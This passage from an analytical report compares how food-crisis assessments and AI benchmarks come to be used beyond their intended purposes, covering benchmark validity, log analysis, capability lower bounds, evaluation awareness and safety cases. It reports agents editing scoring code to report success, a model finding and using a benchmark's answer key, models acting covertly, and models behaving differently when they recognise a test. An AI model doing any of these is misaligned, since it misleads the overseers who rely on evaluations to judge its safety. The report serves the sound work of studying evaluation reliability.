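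Besides reading the index, METR considered other explanations for the speed-up, such as computing power and hiring, and estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. Its best guess was that the pace of progress had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If 80 percent of the extra progress came from AI, AI alone would have produced 1.8 years of progress in a year, just under the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, nevertheless thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. The estimate is too uncertain to establish whether it had, and outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, on which the answer depends, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

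### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also provides for evaluations to help decide which general-purpose models have "systemic risk" and therefore face extra duties. The category depends mainly on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act calls for judging this with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. It presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

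The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The criteria it must consider include benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, as well as its number of users and the size of its training data. Once a model is in the category, its provider must evaluate it for systemic risks.

Classifying models by their test results is therefore a planned use of evaluations under the Act, but authorising benchmarks in general does not make a particular benchmark suitable. If the Commission designated a model because of its time horizon, that result would give some support to a finding about autonomy in software work. The Commission would need other evidence to conclude that the model was unusually capable in biology, because METR does not claim that the time horizon covers biology.

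### Investment, budgets and procurement

Financial uses are harder to trace than company thresholds, because investors rarely publish their reasons. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the highest time horizon, and says it is only a slight exaggeration that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

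This journalist's account describes attention to the chart but does not show that any investor would have paid less if a score had been lower. An investor who did so would have relied on very imprecise figures. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, about twice that of the previous leader, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

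Better evidence would come from an investment committee's memo or a company's share prospectus. A prospectus might, for example, cite a rising METR time horizon as a reason to expect higher revenue. That would be a new use, since METR measures performance on test tasks, not what customers will pay. The company could support that inference with records showing that sales rose when time horizons did.

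The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has cited benchmarks in an argument about industrial strategy. Its *Two Loops* (2026) says that top American models remain ahead on key benchmarks, but it also considers prices, licensing and adoption. The benchmark gap alone could not justify a particular sum, but if Congress later funded a programme in response, the committee record might show whether the gap influenced the amount.

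In 2025, CAISI reported that Chinese models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that models such as DeepSeek's posed risks to developers, according to SCMP's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. In procurement, a security test could support a rule against using a model for sensitive work if the test covered the way the agency meant to run the model, but a low mathematics score could not support such a rule.

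A tender that set a minimum benchmark score would be direct evidence that the benchmark was being used in procurement. If a ministry required 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 without naming a harness, GPT-6 Astra would pass with the Provider Adapter harness and fail with the Standard one. Even if the tender named the harness, the ministry would have to show that skill at unfamiliar puzzles predicts how well a system handles the ministry's casework, for example by testing several systems on a sample of closed cases.

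## Studies of AI evaluations: how far the same risk applies

Manuals and press reports show what the makers of an AI test intended and who quoted the result. They give less information about whether the makers hear of new uses, or whether the scores are good enough for those uses. Researchers have studied both questions by interviewing developers, reviewing published benchmarks and reading records of AI systems' test runs.

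### What benchmark developers know about use

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built or maintained safety benchmarks, which test how readily a system produces harmful output such as hate speech or misinformation. They recruited them through professional contacts and social media, and spoke to each for about an hour between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one in academia.

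The developers hoped their benchmarks would help people measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they often did not know whether anyone was using the benchmarks. One had posted his on a public website and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether other developers had adopted it. Developers in industry did not rely on published benchmarks for their own safety work. They used red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), user logs and user feedback, and kept changing their tests.

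Mandate drift is hard to detect under these conditions because a benchmark's developer can state its intended use but not which decisions people went on to base on its scores. FAO, by contrast, has commissioned evaluations of who uses the IPC and for what.

The interviews also suggest a limit to the problem. If a company's safety team ignores a published benchmark, the score cannot affect the team's decisions. Li and colleagues report that an earlier interview study, *More than Marketing?* (2024), found that people who work with benchmarks generally know the benchmarks' weaknesses and often consider them insufficient for decisions. The risk of drift may therefore be greatest for outsiders, such as a small business or a ministry, who can see the public score but not the company's internal tests. One of the five developers thought companies publicise safety benchmarks partly for public relations,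 and another worried that the scores give "a false sense" of safety.

Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. He set an expiry date for each set of questions because companies could train models on them once they were published. The others had no plans to update theirs, citing the cost or the lack of feedback. Five people are far too few to show how common regular updating is. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of developers who do it would run from under 1 percent to about 72 percent.

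### Reviews of published benchmarks

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024. The researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre but wrote in their own names. They started from well-cited criticisms of benchmarks, then traced the works these cited and the works that cited them, keeping only those mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. Because of this selection, the review is a good catalogue of possible problems but cannot show how common they are.

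The problems include poor documentation, test questions that leak into training data, and companies that tune their models to the test. Scores on some safety benchmarks also closely track general capability, which matters especially for safety decisions because a company could improve its "safety" score just by making its model more capable. Eriksson and colleagues also note that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in showing that high-risk systems are accurate, robust and secure, so weak benchmarks could affect legal compliance as well as marketing.

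*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how common the faults are in benchmark papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189. An AI model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected and coded the final 445.

| What the paper did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2 percent |
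| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4 percent |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2 percent |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 percent |

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two models, and model A answers 74 percent of 200 questions correctly while model B answers 70 percent. If the questions are a random sample and the models' errors are independent, the 95 percent interval for A's lead over B runs from about −5 to +13 percentage points. Model B could well be better, but the buyer would not know that from the two scores alone.

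For the 53.4 percent figure, reviewers counted evidence that a benchmark measures a concept, such as the use of real programming tasks to measure programming skill. A decision to release a model or buy a product needs further evidence, so the figure does not mean that half of the benchmarks are ready for use in such decisions. For example, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but they want more clarity when people use the scores to make claims about logical reasoning.

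The review's percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review may also miss tests that companies release without peer review, and it covers nothing after 2024. Some prominent tests do better than the average conference paper. METR, for instance, publishes wide confidence intervals with its time horizons.

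New benchmarks also lose their value quickly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which could no longer separate the leading models well. These included 54.5 percent of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 percent of those less than two years old.

### What the records of a test reveal

An AI agent may take thousands of steps during a test, but most benchmarks report only whether it passed or failed. Logs record the agent's instructions, actions and results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues read hundreds of them for *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) and compared their findings with reports from organisations such as METR and AISI.

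Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to hacking exercises in online blogs, returned solutions written for one particular test, or changed the scoring code to report success. Others were too low because of tool-use errors, which accounted for at least half of the failed tasks in some evaluations, or faulty scoring. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent.

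The most detailed example is τ-Bench Airline, which tests AI agents as customer service staff. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings in a database and has to follow the airline's written policy. Kirgis and colleagues ran 13 models and measured the share of tasks each completed in all five attempts. They then checked the tasks with AI judges and by hand, and found faults in 25 of the 50: nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average score rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

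The average score rose from 20.8 percent (10.4 of 50 tasks) to 40.0 percent (10 of 25) because the agents had reliably passed almost none of the faulty tasks. Removing those tasks halved the total and left the number of successes nearly unchanged. The researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which may have made faults that lowered scores easier to find than faults that raised them.

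Even the corrected score is a poor guide to which agent an airline should use. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy, for example to grant an improper refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline that chose between them on the overall score alone would be using a measure of task completion to judge how well each agent resists persuasion.

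Reading logs takes some time, and a team that uses AI judges has to check those judges too. Nor can it replace a trial with real customers. But it is an easy way to check whether a system that passed really did the task and whether one that failed was really unable to do it.

### The argument that tests give only lower bounds

Some decisions about AI depend on showing that a system *cannot* do something dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that capability tests cannot show this. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

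1. A system that completes a task in a test is able to do that task.
2. A system that fails may lack the skill, but the testers may also have given it poor tools, too few attempts or too little training for the task. It may even have failed deliberately.
3. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the system's best performance.
4. A capability test therefore establishes a minimum for what the system can do, and no maximum.
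5. Anyone who calls a system safe because it is too weak to do harm needs a maximum.
6. So capability tests cannot certify safety by themselves.

Results from a cybersecurity benchmark support the third premise. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5 percent of the flaws of one type. A team at Google then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71 percent when allowed one attempt and all of them when allowed several. The first result was correct for its test conditions, but a company that had released the model because of that score would have mistaken it for the most the model could do.

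The first premise is weak because an agent may pass a test by finding the answer online. Its score is a lower bound on its ability only if someone has checked that it did the work itself. The fifth premise covers only one way to argue that a model is safe. A company could instead concede that its model has a dangerous skill and argue that safeguards will stop people from using that skill, or that the model will not use it unprompted. Barnett and Thiergart reply that good behaviour in tests cannot establish how a system would behave in new situations, and that nobody has a reliable method for measuring a model's behavioural tendencies.

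A good reply to the argument is to make a narrower claim. To misuse a model, someone has to draw out the dangerous skill, so testers need to know only what attackers could get the model to do, rather than the most it can do. If the testers have better tools than the attackers, more expertise and a version of the model without safety training, their failure is evidence that the attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, though in 2024 they thought existing evaluations fell well short of that standard.

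Suppose expert testers make 60 independent attempts at a type of attack and all fail. The 95 percent upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 5 percent. This result supports a claim such as "amateurs with weaker tools are unlikely to succeed at this attack through our service". It does not cover other attacks, better tools or a government's hackers. It also stops applying if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because the thief could retrain the model. With an open-weight model, attackers start with nearly the same access as the testers.

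More evidence can strengthen a narrow claim. METR, for example, relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend when cheating made its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. But each added source has to bear on the same claim, so ten coding benchmarks would add little to a claim about biology.

Three things have changed since 2024. First, capability tests now find dangerous skills more often, as AISI's did when OpenAI's models broke into its hardest simulated network. Such a finding avoids the problem with failed tests and shifts the argument to whether the safeguards work. Second, researchers have begun to look inside models for signs that they recognise tests, while the 2024 argument addressed behavioural tests. Third, the original problem has got worse. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart warned that a system might recognise a test and behave differently. By February 2026, Bengio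 and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### When a model recognises a test

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", without implying that the model is conscious. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples published by AI companies. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. The questions were so specific that the model guessed it was taking a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

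Models do not always say so when they recognize a test. Anthropic examined internal representations and found signs of recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 percent of a test involving destructive coding. The figure was less than 1 percent for real conversations whose users had agreed to the research. In a different test of a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, about 9 percent of transcripts explicitly mentioned being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few explicit mentions in its own tests and treats such counts as a minimum.

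Recognition matters to a safety decision only if it goes with a change in behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues measure that change by giving a model the same tasks in a setting that resembles a test and in one that resembles ordinary use:

**evaluation differential = rate in test setting − rate in ordinary setting**

In their worked example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test cases, and a company has promised a rate of no more than 10 percent in use. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 percent, which exceeds the promised limit even though the model passed the test.

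Averaging more results does not solve this. Suppose model A misbehaves in none of the test-like cases and in 20 percent of the ordinary ones, while model B misbehaves in 10 percent of both. A benchmark with equal numbers of each kind gives both models a score of 10 percent. Only separate scores show that model A misbehaves twice as often as model B in ordinary cases.

A model's recognition that it is being tested affects some claims more than others. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often it would attempt a break-in is less reliable. The least reliable claim is that some bad behaviour stays below a limit, because the test itself may suppress the behaviour.

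Studies disagree about how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behavior. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. This is good evidence of a causal effect in those models. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effects varied in size and direction between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. These findings can all be true, since a model may detect a test without acting on it, but they mean that nobody can correct safety scores by applying one standard adjustment.

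The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one Anthropic model's alignment (whether it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the test. The evaluator had results but judged that they could not support a conclusion about the model's alignment.

### AI and food-crisis assessment compared

The two fields share some pressures towards drift, though the evidence for them is much thinner in AI.

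| Point | Food-crisis assessment | AI evaluation | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce alternatives | Other data seldom cover the whole country | Outsiders rarely see companies' internal tests | Interviews in both fields; the effect on AI users is an analogy |
| Demand for one number | Donors and governments wait for one count | Launches and news reports lead with one score | Interviews in aid; only documents in AI |
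| Producers with a stake | Some agencies supply data and deliver aid | Companies sell the models they test | Documented in both; the effect on AI safety results is an analogy |
| Repeating the test | Nobody can survey last July again | Testers can rerun the same model on the same tasks | Direct evidence |
| Age of results | Months, with a stated end date | Often months, usually with no end date | Manuals in aid; reviews and interviews in AI |
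| Who does the testing | Several organisations have to agree | A company can test its own model and publish alone | Documents in both |
| Response to the test | People may change their answers | Models may change their behaviour | Measured in both, with mixed results in AI |

**Scarce alternatives.** In the aid interviews, some planners explained why they reused a hunger map. The AI studies show that companies keep their more relevant tests private, but none of the researchers asked a ministry or business why it relied on a public score. These users may have had nothing better, or they may have liked a number that everyone recognised. Interviews with procurement officers could show which reason applied.

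A high coding score helps an AI company sell its model, while a high hacking score may oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. The company could therefore be under pressure to raise one result and lower the other, even though both reflect the same underlying skill. This would be hard to detect with a bunching test, which looks for scores clustered near a threshold. The IPC study had thousands of area assessments, but AI companies release too few leading models for a visible cluster to form near any one safety threshold.

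The main advantage of AI evaluations is that they can be repeated. A business that doubts a customer service score can run the model on 200 of its own closed cases, but an aid agency that doubts a hunger count cannot go back to the month of the survey. So the argument that drift is justified because an emergency leaves no time to check is often weaker for AI. That argument is stronger for safety tests that need an unreleased model or one with its safeguards off, because outsiders need the company's permission to run them.

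Unlike an IPC classification, a benchmark score usually has no expiry date, and it can stay on a website long after developers have changed the model or found better tools for it. GPT-4 Turbo's low score on software flaws was out of date about two months after the benchmark appeared, although the model had not changed.

WFP has a stake in IPC results but must agree on them with governments and other organisations, whereas an AI company can choose a test, run it, score it and announce the result on its own. Outside testers such as METR and AISI provide a check, though METR has said that OpenAI could block conclusions based on confidential information.

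**Response to the test.** People react to assessment too, as Colombia's poverty scores showed, but researchers there could compare the scores with surveys that did not affect benefits. AI testers can attempt something similar by disguising a test as ordinary work, but the system may be better than they are at telling the two apart. Some tests, such as competition puzzles, have no equivalent in ordinary use to compare with.

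### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest proposal to adopt is for developers to name the decisions that a result can support. Reynolds does this for his diagnostic benchmark. Bean and colleagues provide a checklist in which developers define what they measure, report uncertainty and justify the test's relevance, and they suggest publishing the completed checklist with each benchmark. Neither Reynolds nor Bean and colleagues test whether such statements change what users do. The *Loomis* case gives reason for caution, since the judge mentioned the COMPAS scores despite a written warning.

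A statement about use also helps little if the developer never hears from users. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could collect reports of how people use benchmarks and pass them on to developers. They also want shared rules for retiring a benchmark, for instance when all the leading models score near the top.

Each use of an evaluation needs its own validation, because a good average can hide failures in rare categories. In Reynolds's small pilot, an AI judge graded 54 answers from a set of 18 test items and agreed with Reynolds's labels between 67 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the kind of label. But most labels belonged to one common category, and the judge matched none of those Reynolds had marked as a safety risk. Such a judge might still be useful for a rough count of ordinary successes, but not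 for catching dangerous answers. The labels came from one person, so the pilot illustrates the problem without establishing how often it occurs.

The analysis of τ-Bench is better evidence that this kind of checking finds errors. It identified specific faults in half of the tasks, and the researchers later learned that another team had already found many of the same ones. Several coding leaderboards now release logs, which lets outsiders do such checks. To show that the checks also improve decisions, researchers would have to compare the choices of buyers or regulators who received the results with the choices of those who did not.

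Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. An auditor might conclude that a model *can* find a type of software flaw, but that the test does not establish how often it would do so in use. They have applied the method only in hindsight, to three published incidents, so it could not yet have changed a release decision.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes growing interest in AI safety cases since 2024, when AISI made them a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks.

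The method resembles Kane's approach to school tests, because it forces the company to write down each step between the evidence and the decision. To argue that amateurs could not use a model for a certain cyberattack, a company might have to defend four claims:

1. Expert testers tried the attack with better tools than amateurs have, and found how much help the model gives.
2. Filters block requests for that help.
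3. Staff would notice and stop a user who got past the filters.
4. Nobody can steal the model and run it without the filters.

A capability test mainly provides evidence about the first of the four claims. If the argument requires all four to be true, and the company is independently 95 percent confident in each, it should be about 81 percent confident in the whole argument (0.95⁴). A reviewer can then ask which claim is weakest.

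Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI safety cases often assume that a model which fails a test cannot do the harm being tested for, and that warning signs will appear before dangerous skills do. Writing these assumptions down makes them easier to challenge but no more likely to be true. Specialists in the wider safety field object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers tend to treat a safety case as a justification written after development, when it should guide decisions throughout a system's life. That would mean reopening the case each time a model gains new tools or users after release.

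The use of safety cases in nuclear power supports their use in AI only by analogy, and engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how large AI models fail. Direct evidence would come from AI releases where a safety case led a company to add a safeguard, narrow a claim or hold back a model, and from incidents that a safety case had covered or omitted.
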